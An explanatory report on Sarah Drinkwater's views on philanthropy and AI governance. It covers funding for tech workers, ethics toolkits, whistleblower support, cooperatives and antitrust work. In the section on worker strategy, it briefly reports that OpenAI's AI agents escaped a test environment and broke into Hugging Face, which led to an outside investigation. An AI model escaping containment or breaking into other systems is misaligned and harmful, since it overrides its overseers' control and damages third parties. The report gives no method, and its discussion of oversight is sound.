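# Sarah Drinkwater's views on how philanthropy should shape AI governance

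## Who Sarah Drinkwater is and which views are hers

Sarah Drinkwater is a British technology investor and former journalist. From 2018 she directed work on responsible technology at Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up in 2004. "Responsible tech" was the name of Omidyar Network's programme and is the usual short name for the movement to make digital technology safe, fair and accountable to the people it affects. Her writing and interviews from those years mostly address what a funder with money but no legal authority should pay for if it wants the technology industry to answer to the public.

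AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company practices that determine how people build and use AI, is one part of that problem, and she approached it indirectly. Most of what she published on the industry predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In it, she discusses AI in the form of biased algorithms, surveillance and facial recognition, and seldom as a subject of its own. Readers therefore have to infer her view of AI governance from her views on the industry as a whole, and keep her views separate from what Omidyar Network has published on AI since she left.

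### Career

Drinkwater grew up in Worcester, where her family always had computers in the house. Her father was a developer, and she was the first in her family to go to university. She wrote for the Guardian and other newspapers and magazines, and in the 2000s kept a fashion blog that, by her account, had hundreds of thousands of readers. She told Maddyness, a startup news site, in 2024 that she next led the community team at Qype, a local reviews site, until Yelp bought it. She then started the Local Guides team at Google Maps, which works with the volunteers who contribute reviews and photographs.

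After that she ran Campus London, the startup space Google had opened in 2012. She held the post from 2014 to 2018, according to *Sarah Drinkwater*, Lewin's (2019) profile for the startup publication Sifted. Drinkwater recalled that the early London scene could feel closed to anyone without the right background, and at Campus she built networks for parents, people of colour and female founders.

She joined Omidyar Network in 2018 as director of its Tech and Society Solutions Lab. The lab's job was to "test and scale interventions" that would increase the industry's contribution to a healthy society, according to CogX's conference biography, *Sarah Drinkwater*. By January 2020, when she moved from London to San Francisco, her title was director of beneficial technology. Other biographies call her head of the Responsible Technology team, but all these titles describe much the same job. In June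 2023 she announced Common Magic, a venture fund she runs alone, which backs products built around a community of users. She had by then raised a third of her £10 million target, Tech.eu's *Moving at angel speed without the traditional VC formality* reported.

Her departure date from Omidyar Network is harder to establish. No announcement turned up, so the date has to come from speaker biographies, which conference organisers often reuse. She was still there on 8 March 2021, when Clifford (2021), in the podcast episode *Sarah Drinkwater*, introduced her as its director of beneficial tech. London Tech Week's *Sarah Drinkwater* still gave her that job in June 2022, but the organisers may well have pasted in an old biography, since the text matches UX London's *Sarah Drinkwater* from a year earlier word for word. By 25 May 2023, Infoshare's speaker page, *Sarah Drinkwater*, listed the job in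 the past tense and described her as "working on something new".

The only source that dates her time at Omidyar Network is a weak one, an unsigned directory profile titled *Sarah Drinkwater*. It lists her roles there from 2018 to 2021, then work as a senior adviser to Protocol Labs, a developer of network protocols, in 2021 and 2022. She confirmed the Protocol Labs work to Maddyness but gave no dates. She left Omidyar Network between March 2021 and May 2023, most likely in 2021, so she had already gone when it set out its position on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) in September 2023. Her part in anything the organisation issued between the spring of 2021 and the spring of 2023 remains uncertain.

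### Grants and investments

Omidyar Network is unusual among philanthropies in having two legal arms. Anamitra Deb, a senior vice president, called this a "dual checkbook" in a talk that appears in the Institute of Design's *Shaping an Inclusive AI Future with Anamitra Deb of Omidyar Network* (2025). One arm is a limited liability company, which can make for-profit investments in organisations with a social purpose, usually startups. The other is a foundation, which makes charitable grants to civil society groups for policy work, advocacy and new models of governance. Deb said the network had committed close to $2 billion over twenty years. In 2019 Lewin had put the total at over $1.3 billion, spread across more than 700 organisations.

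A funder may want to make both grants and investments because they support different kinds of work. Suppose it believes that advertising pushes social networks towards harmful design. It can give grants to researchers who document the harm or campaigners who press for a law, work that will never earn revenue. It can also invest in a company that charges its users a subscription. If that company does well, other founders will have a commercial reason to copy it, which no research report could give them. A foundation that only makes grants has a harder time building such a company, while an ordinary venture fund has a harder time paying for research or campaigns because it owes its own backers a return. Deb argued for doing both because a funder must diagnose what is wrong with technology and also show people an alternative that works. One awkward consequence is that the organisation may come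 to own shares in the kind of company its grantees want governments to restrain.

Deb was speaking years after Drinkwater left, but Drinkwater's team had already made both investments and grants. Her UX London biography lists the team's work as "select for-profit investments, grantmaking and community-building". Community-building mattered to her at least as much as the money. She told Lewin that Omidyar Network was working "to change entire scenes", partly by building tools and infrastructure, such as guides for product teams. The rest was what she called movement building, which meant getting people to talk about neglected issues such as digital identity and financial inclusion. The recipients named in the unsigned profile include the Mozilla Foundation, the Center for Humane Technology and Coworker.org, which supports workers who organise. These are non-profits, so grants may have made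 up more of her programme than investments did, though the list is short and nobody has confirmed it.

### What she thinks is wrong with the industry

Her fullest signed statement is *We shape our technology; then technology shapes us*, a 2018 essay for Doteveryone, a British think tank on responsible technology. (According to the unsigned profile, her programme also funded Doteveryone.) Two years later she discussed some of the same topics with a journalist from the technology site Built In, in an interview titled *The Responsible Tech Movement Just Got Its Field Guide* (Tepper, 2020). The occasion was the launch of the Ethical Explorer Pack, a free toolkit for people who design and build products.

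In the essay she wrote that control of technology lay with "too small and similar-looking a group". After years of working with founders and product teams, she doubted that people create most products with bad intent, and she thought many of the harms had been unthinkable a few years earlier. Her explanation was closer to ignorance than malice, because people who resemble one another overlook the same things. She wanted more women and people from ethnic minorities in charge, but she also asked how companies could avoid hiring only people from the same places with the same sort of education.

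In an example from her own career, she told Lewin that most events at Campus had taken place in the morning or evening, when it was hard for parents to attend, and that she saw the problem only once she had a baby herself. Her son has one hand, and almost none of the products she uses work for him. She also thought a narrow elite was bad at judging whom to trust. She told Tepper that Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos, had impressed her at a conference largely because Holmes was the only woman on the main stage. She thought the audience would have spotted the charlatan sooner if more women had been on stage.

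Drinkwater also complained in 2018 that "so much comes back to business models", by which she meant both how companies earn revenue and who funds them. She called for urgent work on alternatives to "MAUs and adverts". MAUs are monthly active users, a standard measure of growth. A company that sells advertising earns more when more people spend more time on its product, whether or not that time benefits them, and investors who reward user growth strengthen this incentive. She noted that equity crowdfunding and sales of digital tokens had given some European founders other ways to raise money, but thought that any startup hoping to become large would still end up taking venture capital. She advised founders to think hard about what they measured and to choose flexible investors. She also wanted a major venture fund to declare responsible growth one of its core goals.

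By 2020 her emphasis had moved to size. "I think scale and size is the source of many of our problems," she told Tepper. She described the dominant companies as sources of unchecked power whose business models were harming users, societies and democracy, and she asked for "clear regulation for those massive companies". This was a change from the 2018 essay, which mentions policymakers only in a list of people who ought to show ethical leadership and directs its practical steps to universities, product teams, founders and investors. She also wanted startups with different forms of governance that would not be "blitzscaling", the Silicon Valley term for putting fast growth above everything else.

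She asserted her point about scale more than she argued for it. She made it at the end of an answer about a grocery delivery company that she thought treated its workers better than its rivals did, and she did not say which harms come from size and which from the business model that made a company big. The distinction matters to a funder because a subscription company as large as Facebook would be a success if advertising causes the harm, but another problem if size does. Her talk of startups that want to be "sustainable" suggests that she worried about both.

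Drinkwater wrote in 2018 that technology "can and should help us do and be more", but that too much of the time it did not. She said nearly the same thing in 2020, and rejected the idea that responsibility means less innovation. She told Lewin that "ethics" and "responsibility", the vocabulary of her own field, struck her as "dry and dusty, finger-wagging words". She preferred to talk about better business: who is on the team, whose money the founders take and what values they settle on early. A funder with this outlook will want to change who builds technology and on what terms, but will have little interest in stopping people from building it.

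In the essay's one example about AI, Drinkwater praised the moral courage of the chief executive of Kairos, a facial recognition company, who had refused to sell to the government because he thought the technology too volatile and feared it could reinforce racial bias. She did not discuss what should happen when a less scrupulous competitor takes the contract, at which point a voluntary refusal no longer protects anyone and a law might be needed.

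### The sources, and whose view is whose

Drinkwater has written no book or long paper on philanthropy. The record consists of signed posts, interviews, slide decks and podcasts. Signed posts are the best evidence of her views, followed by printed interviews, which may have been edited (Built In cut its interview for length and clarity). For several podcasts, the only text is the host's summary, which gives the topics but not her answers. Clifford talked to her for nearly two hours on topics including the trade-offs of scale and the role of talent in regulating Big Tech. In their summary of *Responsible technology and ethical venture capital*, Gall and Riggins list storytelling as a route to accountability and the limits of corporations and universities as topics.

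The episode closest to AI governance is EqualAI's *Sarah Drinkwater*, in which the host asked her what responsible AI is and why we do not have it. Her answer cannot count as evidence here because only a description of the episode was available.

A view counts as Drinkwater's if she signed the text or an interviewer quoted her. Anything Omidyar Network published under its own name while she worked there is the organisation's view, even where her team probably contributed. Its publications after she left represent its later position, as does Deb's talk, including his claim that AI companions carry more risk than benefit for anyone under 18. The same applies to remarks by Michele Jawando, whom Omidyar Network appointed chief executive in March 2026, on how far present decisions about AI will shape the next century. Drinkwater may agree with Deb and Jawando, but she has said nothing that shows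 it.

Since 2023 she has talked about AI mainly as an investor and a writer. She told Maddyness in 2024 that she cared less about a technology than about the problem it solved and for whom, and that advances at the frontier of AI were often "in search of an enterprise use case". In July of that year Common Magic joined a €1.45 million funding round for trail, a Munich company whose software helps firms document their AI systems and prepare for the EU's AI Act. Tech.eu's *trail secures €1.45M pre-seed funding to enable trustworthy AI systems* (2024) quotes two other investors but not her. The investment shows that she saw a business in compliance with AI rules, but not what she thinks of the rules themselves. Judging by their hosts' notes, two podcasts from after the fund's launch, Ledger (2023) and the undated *Going Solo Odin*, deal with communities and founders.

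She came closest to a political view of generative AI in *This investor writes memos like short*, an interview with the newsletter chiefwordofficer that dates from about September 2025, judging by the news printed alongside it. She uses the chatbot Claude for research but will not paste its text into her investment memos, because she works out what she thinks by writing. When the interviewer raised the effect of generative AI on reading, she said she feared that reading and writing were becoming a luxury good, and that people who lose the ability to construct an argument also lose power. She did not blame AI alone, and gave the example of children whose parents do not read and who get an iPad instead.

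The sources read for this report contain nothing from her since 2023 on how governments or companies should govern AI, and nothing from any year on safety-focused funders, whose AI grants aim mainly to prevent catastrophes from advanced systems. She may have discussed either subject elsewhere, such as in her newsletter, which had 104 subscribers when she spoke to chiefwordofficer.

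## Funding technology workers, ethics toolkits and whistleblowers

Drinkwater thought a funder should back people who already worked in the technology industry. Drinkwater (2020) argued in *Why we're investing in the rise of the responsible tech worker* that much of the change technology needs will come from insiders who speak up, push back against harmful products and design better ones. These "responsible tech workers" could be engineers at large companies or founders of startups.

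Drinkwater said little about why employees should succeed where outside critics had failed. One reason follows from her belief that few people set out to do harm. If harm is usually a mistake, the people who build a product can catch it before it reaches the public. She gave another reason to Tepper in July 2020, calling "talent risk" a very real way into the conversation. A company that cannot hire or keep engineers has a problem its board will notice, regardless of the board's views on ethics. This leverage depends on engineers being hard to replace, so a weak job market would reduce it.

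### Five kinds of support

Her June 2020 post lists five things such workers need, with an example of each:

- **Education.** ResponsibleCS brings ethics into undergraduate computer science. Drinkwater had complained in 2018 that technical students often spent no time on ethical dilemmas.
- **Practical tools.** Her example was Omidyar Network's own EthicalOS, a 2018 toolkit for spotting the risks of a product in advance.
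- **Ways to push back.** Coworker helps technology workers organise, both inside their companies and more widely.
- **New models and narratives.** She named Tristan Harris and the Center for Humane Technology, who promoted "time well spent" as a measure of a product's success.
- **Shared spaces and infrastructure.** The Trust and Safety Professional Association, then the newest grantee, is a membership body for the people who write and enforce the rules on what users may do online.

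Trust and safety teams handle problems ranging from financial fraud to content moderation, and Drinkwater thought the industry had undervalued them. Facebook, Google and Twitter all supported the new association, and their support might have made it a trade body for the largest platforms. She stressed that only individuals could become members, and Omidyar Network designed its grant to bring in smaller companies.

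A course or toolkit is most useful to staff whose managers will listen. Of Drinkwater's five examples, Coworker offers the most to staff without such managers, and her programme soon supported more work of that kind. In early 2021 Drinkwater and Aniyia Williams, a principal on her team, reported in *Our year in responsible tech* that they had funded Logic School, which taught technology workers about creative protest, and helped launch Coworker's Solidarity Fund, which assists employees and contractors who have faced retaliation for organising. Two further grants went to Ethical Source and the Corporate Accountability Lab, which work on licences that let open-source developers set terms for the use of their code that reflect their values.

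### From executives to workers

Drinkwater wrote in her 2018 essay that responsible technology "comes down to ethical leadership". Her list of leaders included employees, policymakers and the media, but both people she held up as examples ran companies. One was the head of Kairos, who refused to sell facial recognition to the government. The other was Marc Benioff of Salesforce, whom she praised for counting employees, customers and communities among the people his company should serve.

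By 2021 she had largely given up on executives. She and Williams wrote that nobody could expect them to regulate themselves, because they answer to shareholders who want the most profit. Omidyar Network's *Tech Whistleblowing* (2021), the slides for a session the two women hosted that February, says more bluntly that change "will not come from executives but from workers stepping into their power". The slides for their March session, Omidyar Network's *The Tech Worker Labor Movement* (2021), repeat the line. Omidyar Network published both decks, but the post Drinkwater signed with Williams shows that she held much the same view.

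She never explained what changed her mind. An episode from the year of her essay fits her later view better than her earlier one. In June 2018 some Microsoft employees called on the company to drop its contract with the US immigration enforcement agency, which was then separating migrant children from their parents. Fortune (2018) reported that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, called the policy "cruel and abusive" and promised to lobby against it, but kept the contract. Even Kairos, whose refusal she admired, said it wanted federal law on facial recognition. Before Drinkwater turned to workers, Irani (2018) had argued in *The Good Fight* that they could guide the ethics of the technology giants through solidarity.

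In their 2021 post, Drinkwater and Williams wrote that executives have no incentive to behave well, but then predicted that companies with strong values would attract customers, investors and the best recruits, which would give executives an incentive. The two claims are consistent only if workers create that incentive by refusing to join or stay at companies that behave badly. In that case, the argument again depends on how scarce workers' skills are.

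### What the Ethical Explorer Pack can do

The best-known tool from these years is the Ethical Explorer Pack, which Omidyar Network released in July 2020. The design studio Artefact developed it from EthicalOS, which Omidyar Network had produced with the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation. Drinkwater (2020) wrote in *Introducing the Ethical Explorer Pack* that it was mainly for workers at startups and small and medium-sized technology companies. The pack contains a field guide, stickers and eight cards on "risk zones" such as surveillance, addiction and outsized power, plus a blank card for a team to add its own risk. According to Artefact's *The Ethical Explorer Pack*, each risk card has three types of question to help a team work out where it stands, anticipate risks and "lead the way". The guide also includes five activities for individuals and groups.

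The guiding question for the card on algorithmic bias is "How will we promote fairness?" Cool Hunting's *Omidyar Network + Artefact's "The Ethical Explorer Pack" Tech Toolkit* lists it with the other seven. Suppose a startup is building a model that ranks job applicants, using records of whom its customers hired in the past ten years, and a designer brings this card to the weekly meeting.

The team starts by assessing its current position. An engineer realises that nobody has compared the model's results for men and women, so she runs a test. The model shortlists 120 of 600 men (20%) and 40 of 400 women (10%). Women are therefore shortlisted at half the rate of men, far below the four-fifths that US regulators use as a rough threshold for possible discrimination.

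The team then turns to the risks. Deleting the gender field may not help, because the model can infer gender from a career break or the name of a college. If recruiters read only the shortlist, they won't see the women it left out, and the next year's model will be trained on this year's hires. When the team asks how it could lead the way, someone suggests training the model on how well people did the job instead of on who got hired. Others want to check selection rates before every release and let rejected applicants ask for a human review.

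The meeting has produced a new number and some practical repairs. If the product manager agrees, the startup will sell a fairer model. But if a customer expects delivery on Friday and the manager refuses to wait, the pack gives the engineer no power to stop the release. Its use is voluntary, it creates no duty to tell anyone outside the company about the test, and it does not protect anyone who declines to do the work. The engineer can accept the decision, appeal to someone more senior, resign or go public, but the pack helps little with any of these after the first conversation.

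Drinkwater knew about part of this problem. She wrote that some companies do not welcome open discussion of product decisions, and she took part in Artefact's webinar *Advocating for responsible tech in your organization*, on how to raise concerns when a launch is close and nobody wants to slow down. Her claims for such tools also became more modest. In 2019 she told Lewin that EthicalOS would help product teams "make the right decisions". A year later she told Cool Hunting that the new cards showed workers how to recognise and question the decisions they make, rather than telling them what to do.

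There is little evidence of the pack's effect. Cool Hunting reported that thousands of people had downloaded or ordered it. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, said in *Ethical Explorer* (2021) that it had had "some productive conversations" with the pack. Drinkwater told Tepper that the pack would succeed if engineers and product managers who had never thought about these questions began to ask them. It may well have worked by that standard, but such conversations don't necessarily change the products a company releases.

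Critics of voluntary ethics object that it does not change who holds power, because the people who could overrule engineers still can. MIT Media Lab's *A discovery process for spotting unconscious biases and structural inequalities*, a comparable set of cards, includes this objection. Its oversight card warns that ethical principles are "futile unless monitored and enforced" and recommends a diverse oversight body with formal authority.

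Drinkwater replied that tools belong alongside regulation. In the interview with Tepper promoting the pack, she also asked for clear rules for the largest companies. Her June post lists support for workers next to separate work on holding executives to the law and promoting competition. Her colleague Wafa Ben-Hassine similarly argued in Cheney (2021), *Tech companies can't make tech more trustworthy on their own, expert says*, that governments, researchers and civil society all had to take part in governance.

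This is a reasonable defence of the toolkit, but it implies that the toolkit depends heavily on regulation. A manager will find it hard to ignore the engineer's test result if the company could lose a discrimination case over it. Without a law against discrimination, the card's effect depends on the manager's conscience. Drinkwater did not say which rules should accompany the pack, or how a funder should divide its money between toolkits and campaigns for legislation.

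### Unions and the Gebru case

Unions let workers put pressure on a manager who has already refused. Drinkwater and Tracy Williams (January 2021) backed two organising drives in *Omidyar Network applauds tech employees who are demanding a voice through unionization*. (Williams, who ran Omidyar Network's work on reforming capitalism, is not the co-author of the annual review.) At Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, nearly 6,000 workers were about to vote on whether to unionise. At Google, several hundred employees had just formed the Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company, and more than 500 others had joined since the announcement.

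The two women argued that the economic power of large companies had spread into politics and damaged democracy, and that stronger workers would be a counterweight. A Bessemer worker quoted in the post complained of horrible working conditions, whereas the Google staff wanted to control "what we work on and how it is used" and were not asking for higher pay. The Google staff's demand is much closer to one about AI governance.

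Drinkwater and her co-author traced the Google union to years of earlier organising and to the departure of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studied race and AI and co-led the company's AI ethics team. They wrote that Google ousted her in December 2020, ostensibly over a disagreement about her team's research, after she had spoken up for employees from minorities. They called her termination a defining moment that galvanised many staff on their way to forming the union.

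Google denied firing her, saying that she had set conditions for staying that it could not meet and that it had accepted her resignation. The paper at issue warned of the costs and biases of large language models, the technology later used in ChatGPT. Sears (2021), writing for the MacArthur Foundation, also named her case one of two striking events in AI that year.

On either account, the case raises doubts about change from within. Gebru was senior and well known, and her job was to find the kind of harm that Drinkwater wanted workers to find, but Google still decided whether her team's research could appear under the company's name. Her departure drew far more attention to the paper than Google's approval would have, so she may have had more influence as a public critic than as an employee.

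The Bessemer workers rejected the union in April 2021 by 1,798 votes to 738. The National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that runs such elections, ordered a second election because it found that Amazon had interfered in the first. The count in March 2022 was 993 against and 875 in favour, with more than 400 disputed ballots, enough to change the result. In November 2024 a judge at the agency ordered a third vote. Workers at a warehouse on Staten Island won Amazon's first US union election in April 2022.

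The Alphabet Workers Union grew to more than a thousand members at a company with well over 100,000 employees. The union has never won a company-wide election, so Google has no legal duty to bargain with it. A group of YouTube Music contractors voted to join in 2023, but Google denied being their employer and refused to negotiate. The union has given staff a way to organise and a public voice, but far less control over products than its founders wanted.

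### Support for whistleblowers

Omidyar Network took on Ifeoma Ozoma to advise it on how to make it easier for technology workers to speak out publicly after failing to win an argument inside their company. Ozoma had worked on public policy at Google, Facebook and Pinterest, and had blown the whistle on racism, sexism and unequal pay. The February 2021 slides, which feature her work, describe anyone in the industry as a potential whistleblower, from engineers to non-technical staff, and set out two tracks of support.

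One track was information for workers, who needed to know when to call a lawyer, what a reporter can promise a source, how an employer can monitor a company laptop and what had happened to others who spoke out. The other was money for people who had lost their jobs, including grants for therapy and for health insurance, which many Americans get through their employer. Omidyar Network was still working out the scope of these relief funds.

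The information track became *The Tech Worker Handbook*, which Ozoma launched in October 2021 with funding from Omidyar Network, according to Axios' *Tech whistleblower launches site for tech whistleblowers*. Its four guides cover legal questions, the media, security and personal stories, which match the four topics in the slides. Ozoma writes in the handbook that it is not a call to blow the whistle. She points out that technology companies have legal, media and security departments, while workers often have to rely on rumour.

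Ozoma thanks Drinkwater and Aniyia Williams for championing the work and for the time and respect to carry it out independently. This acknowledgement is the clearest evidence that Drinkwater's support for workers led to something they could use. She may have left Omidyar Network by the launch, since Push Conference's *The Ethical Explorer*, a listing for a workshop she gave in 2021, describes her job there as a past one.

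Ozoma also co-sponsored California's Silenced No More Act, which became law in 2021. It lets workers speak about harassment or discrimination at work even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. It extended an earlier law, which covered only sex discrimination and harassment, to race, age, disability and other grounds. The act would have helped an employee in Ozoma's position, but it would not help an engineer worried that a product is dangerous to the public.

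### Tests of the claim

The sessions Drinkwater and Aniyia Williams hosted grew into The Tech We Want, a four-year, $8 million programme that Williams led. It brought together technologists, founders and investors who wanted alternatives to the dominant technology culture, beginning with 15 "Luminaries", including Ozoma. The organisers conceded on the early web page for the series, Omidyar Network's *The Tech We Want*, that the stands people took in 2020 had produced "short-term visibility and gains that are easily lost", and blamed a lack of knowledge, planning and coordination.

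*Philanthropy as Risk Capital* (Sabarre, Bennett and Chavez-Varela, 2025), an article in The Foundation Review, draws on an evaluation of the programme, consultations with 29 outside stakeholders and early lessons from Omidyar Network's grants on generative AI. Its main conclusion is that philanthropy must "show up beyond funding", by signalling what works, sharing lessons openly and creating conditions in which others can act. It credits partnerships based on trust, support for shared infrastructure and work on public narratives.

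Drinkwater would probably agree with these conclusions, since from the start she considered community-building as important as money. But the conclusions come from the funder's own programmes and concern how a funder should behave. They do not show whether The Tech We Want led any company to change a product.

Abdalla (2025) tested this more directly in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*. He searched US newspapers for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft and found 153 after screening 11,859 articles. Leaks to the media and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22%, and lawsuits 16%. The most common cause, at 28%, was pay, benefits and employment status, which suggests that much of this activism had little to do with what the companies were building.

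Reported actions by technology workers peaked in the late 2010s. Workers helped to end Project Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, and to stop Google renewing Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage. Abdalla found that such successes have since become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and write contracts that they cannot cancel in response to worker pressure. His counts rely on newspaper reports, so some of the decline may be in coverage. Even so, Drinkwater's 2021 claim that a "massive tech labor movement" was in its early stages now looks too confident.

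A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 is an example of the problem at a leading AI company. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

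OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

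The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email, but that it had given her access for recruiting and its IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify restricting outside auditors.

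Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence, and OpenAI holds most of it. This is a weakness in a strategy that relies on insiders, because the company also controls their jobs, their access and much of what the public can learn about a dispute. A funder can pay for legal advice or a few months of health insurance, but it cannot restore a researcher's access to the models. The three researchers themselves urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent auditors work inside the company.

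Legal protection for AI staff has improved since Drinkwater's time at Omidyar Network. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower directive to cover reports of breaches of the AI Act. Drinkwater is not known to have commented on these laws or on the OpenAI dismissals.

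The California law goes further than the Silenced No More Act because it covers danger to the public as well as mistreatment at work. But it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks, so it would not protect the engineer with the biased hiring model. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the authority to act, which excludes reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

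## Limiting the power of large AI companies and funding alternatives

Drinkwater wanted governments to regulate the largest technology companies, and new firms with different owners, investors and ambitions to compete with them. She did not expect technology workers to restrain the largest companies alone. She said much more about the new firms than about regulation. In her July 2020 interview with Tepper, she named startups she admired, but when she asked for "clear regulation" she did not name a law, an agency or a practice she would ban.

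### Cooperatives and slower growth

Drinkwater was excited by founders who grew their companies from revenue or found alternatives to ordinary venture capital. She praised Basecamp, a software company, for being completely self-sustaining. She also cited Savvy Cooperative, which is owned by its members but had raised money from what she called indie VCs. She expected cooperatives to become "a massive trend in early stage startups".

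Ownership determines who can stop a harmful decision. Members of a cooperative usually have one vote each, however much they have invested, so patients who own a health data company can block its sale to an advertiser. In an ordinary startup, the founders and investors would make that decision.

The case for slower growth is based on how venture capital funds make money. Suppose a fund raises $1 billion and its backers expect it to triple their money. If it owns 10% of each company when it sells, those companies must be worth a combined $30 billion. Most startups fail, so a few must become enormous, and a profitable firm worth $50 million is of little use to the fund. Mike Kubzansky, then Omidyar Network's chief executive, criticised venture capital on similar grounds in a 2023 essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He added that investors cover companies' losses so that they can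 undercut competitors that pay for growth out of their profits.

Omidyar Network had already backed an alternative, Indie.vc. The fund made small investments in startups that were already operating and took no initial stake, so that founders could concentrate on the business. It closed in 2021 because the institutions that supply most venture money would not back a larger version. Its founder, Bryce Roberts, still expected its companies to produce good returns, so the closure is better evidence of what investors will support than of whether such firms can succeed. Two years later, Kubzansky still described new models of finance and ownership as rare exceptions.

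Alternatives also need protection from the companies they challenge. Omidyar Network says in *Our Vision for a Responsible Tech Future* that it learned from its early investments about the "kill zones" around big platforms. These are markets where a dominant company can copy or buy any newcomer, which discourages others from investing. If that is right, a funder that supports alternatives without also pressing for competition law may be funding companies that the large platforms will then buy.

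### Common Magic

Drinkwater's own fund has some of the same aims. In *Hi I'm Sarah*, an undated Common Magic page that seems to predate the fund, she wrote that technology could give more voice to groups that once had little and that great businesses try to act as responsible citizens. Her biography in Williams and Drinkwater's *The Tech We Want Tech Labor Movement* (2021) already described her as an angel investor in "community solutions + worker power".

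She gave Maddyness a more commercial account. She named the design tool Figma, the code-sharing site GitHub and Hugging Face as examples of the kind of product the fund looks for. She argued that a community helps a company stay close to its customers, and that growth led by users can create a "moat", an advantage that rivals find hard to copy. She looks for founders with grit and insight into behaviour, including people who are older or younger, or who have failed before. She did not mention who owns a company or how it is governed. By then she had made 11 of the 30 to 35 investments that Tech.eu reported she was planning.

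Belonging to a community does not give people control over it. Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, and the programmers who had made the site valuable had no vote on the sale. Adobe agreed to buy Figma for $20 billion in 2022, but objections from European and British competition authorities, rather than from users or investors, ended the deal the following year. A community that people find hard to leave can also create the kind of power that Drinkwater complained about in 2020.

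Her fund is small enough to profit from companies that a billion-dollar fund would ignore, but it still needs them to grow. If it raises its £10 million target and owns 2% of each company at the end, its companies must be worth £1.5 billion in total for it to triple the money. She has also invested alongside the venture firms she once hoped founders could avoid. In May 2026, according to AI Directory's *Ethos raises $22.75M voice-based expert network*, Common Magic invested in Ethos, which uses AI voice interviews to match companies with specialists. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms, led the round. The Next Web (2026) did not list Common Magic among the investors, perhaps because its share was small.

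Judging by her published criteria, Common Magic is ordinary venture investing by someone with a broad view of whom a company should serve. It continues her interest in communities and overlooked founders, but it does little for the alternative ownership she wanted in 2020.

### "Unchecked Power" and the antitrust cases

Omidyar Network had made its own case for regulation in Omidyar Network's *Unchecked Power* (2020), which appeared that February. The paper is unsigned and dates from Drinkwater's time there. She probably shared most of it, since she used the phrase "unchecked power" herself five months later. The argument has five premises:

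1. People and businesses can hardly avoid the dominant platforms, which own essential infrastructure such as search engines, app stores and social networks.
2. These platforms contribute to serious harms, including disinformation, surveillance, addiction and the decline of journalism.
3. The harms come from power that nobody checks. The companies have this power because they dominate their markets, thanks to their unmatched access to consumer data and to network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join.
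4. The usual checks failed, partly because of the companies themselves. They lobbied, bought competitors, spread the idea that regulation kills innovation and gave money or free services to non-profits and researchers who might have criticised them. Many US politicians also understood the technology too poorly to act.
5. Any single remedy would fail, because it could leave other problems untouched or make them worse.

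Omidyar Network argued that if regulators broke up Facebook without a strong privacy law, the smaller networks might compete by collecting even more data. It also argued that a privacy law alone could protect the giants, which already hold the data that a challenger would need. The organisation therefore wanted to combine privacy law and antitrust action with interoperability, which would let users of a new network exchange messages with people on an old one. It also proposed creating a permanent regulator and rethinking the special shares that let founders keep control after selling most of a company.

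The third premise has the same weakness as Drinkwater's claim about scale. If breaking up Facebook could increase surveillance, then advertising must cause at least some of the harm. A more defensible version is that size explains why nobody stopped the harm, because a dominant company that abuses its users can survive losing some of them to a rival or losing in court, while a small one may not. This version supports regulating large companies but doesn't show that small ones will behave better.

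The organisation based its grants on the fourth premise, funding independent research and advocacy at groups including the Open Markets Institute, Public Knowledge and Yale's Thurman Arnold Project, which the economist Fiona Scott Morton led. In 2020 Scott Morton and David Dinielli, a lawyer who advised Omidyar Network, published "roadmaps" for antitrust cases against Google and Facebook. The roadmaps sketched how a US agency might meet the requirements for winning a monopoly case, which are to define a market, show that the company dominates it and prove that the company kept its position by unlawfully excluding rivals. Drinkwater and Williams wrote that they were proud of this help to the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission and dozens of state attorneys general.

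The Department of Justice sued Google over search a few months later, in October 2020. In December, the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook, and a group of states sued Google over advertising technology. The agencies had opened their investigations before the roadmaps appeared, so they might well have sued anyway. In August 2024 a judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in April 2025 another judge ruled against it on advertising technology. Facebook's parent, Meta, won its case in November 2025.

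In September 2025, nearly five years after the search case was filed, the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. But he ordered Google to share some search data with rivals and barred exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini chatbot. These orders are the most concrete limit on a large AI company that can be linked, however loosely, to work Omidyar Network funded while Drinkwater worked there.

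### Omidyar Network's 2023 position on generative AI

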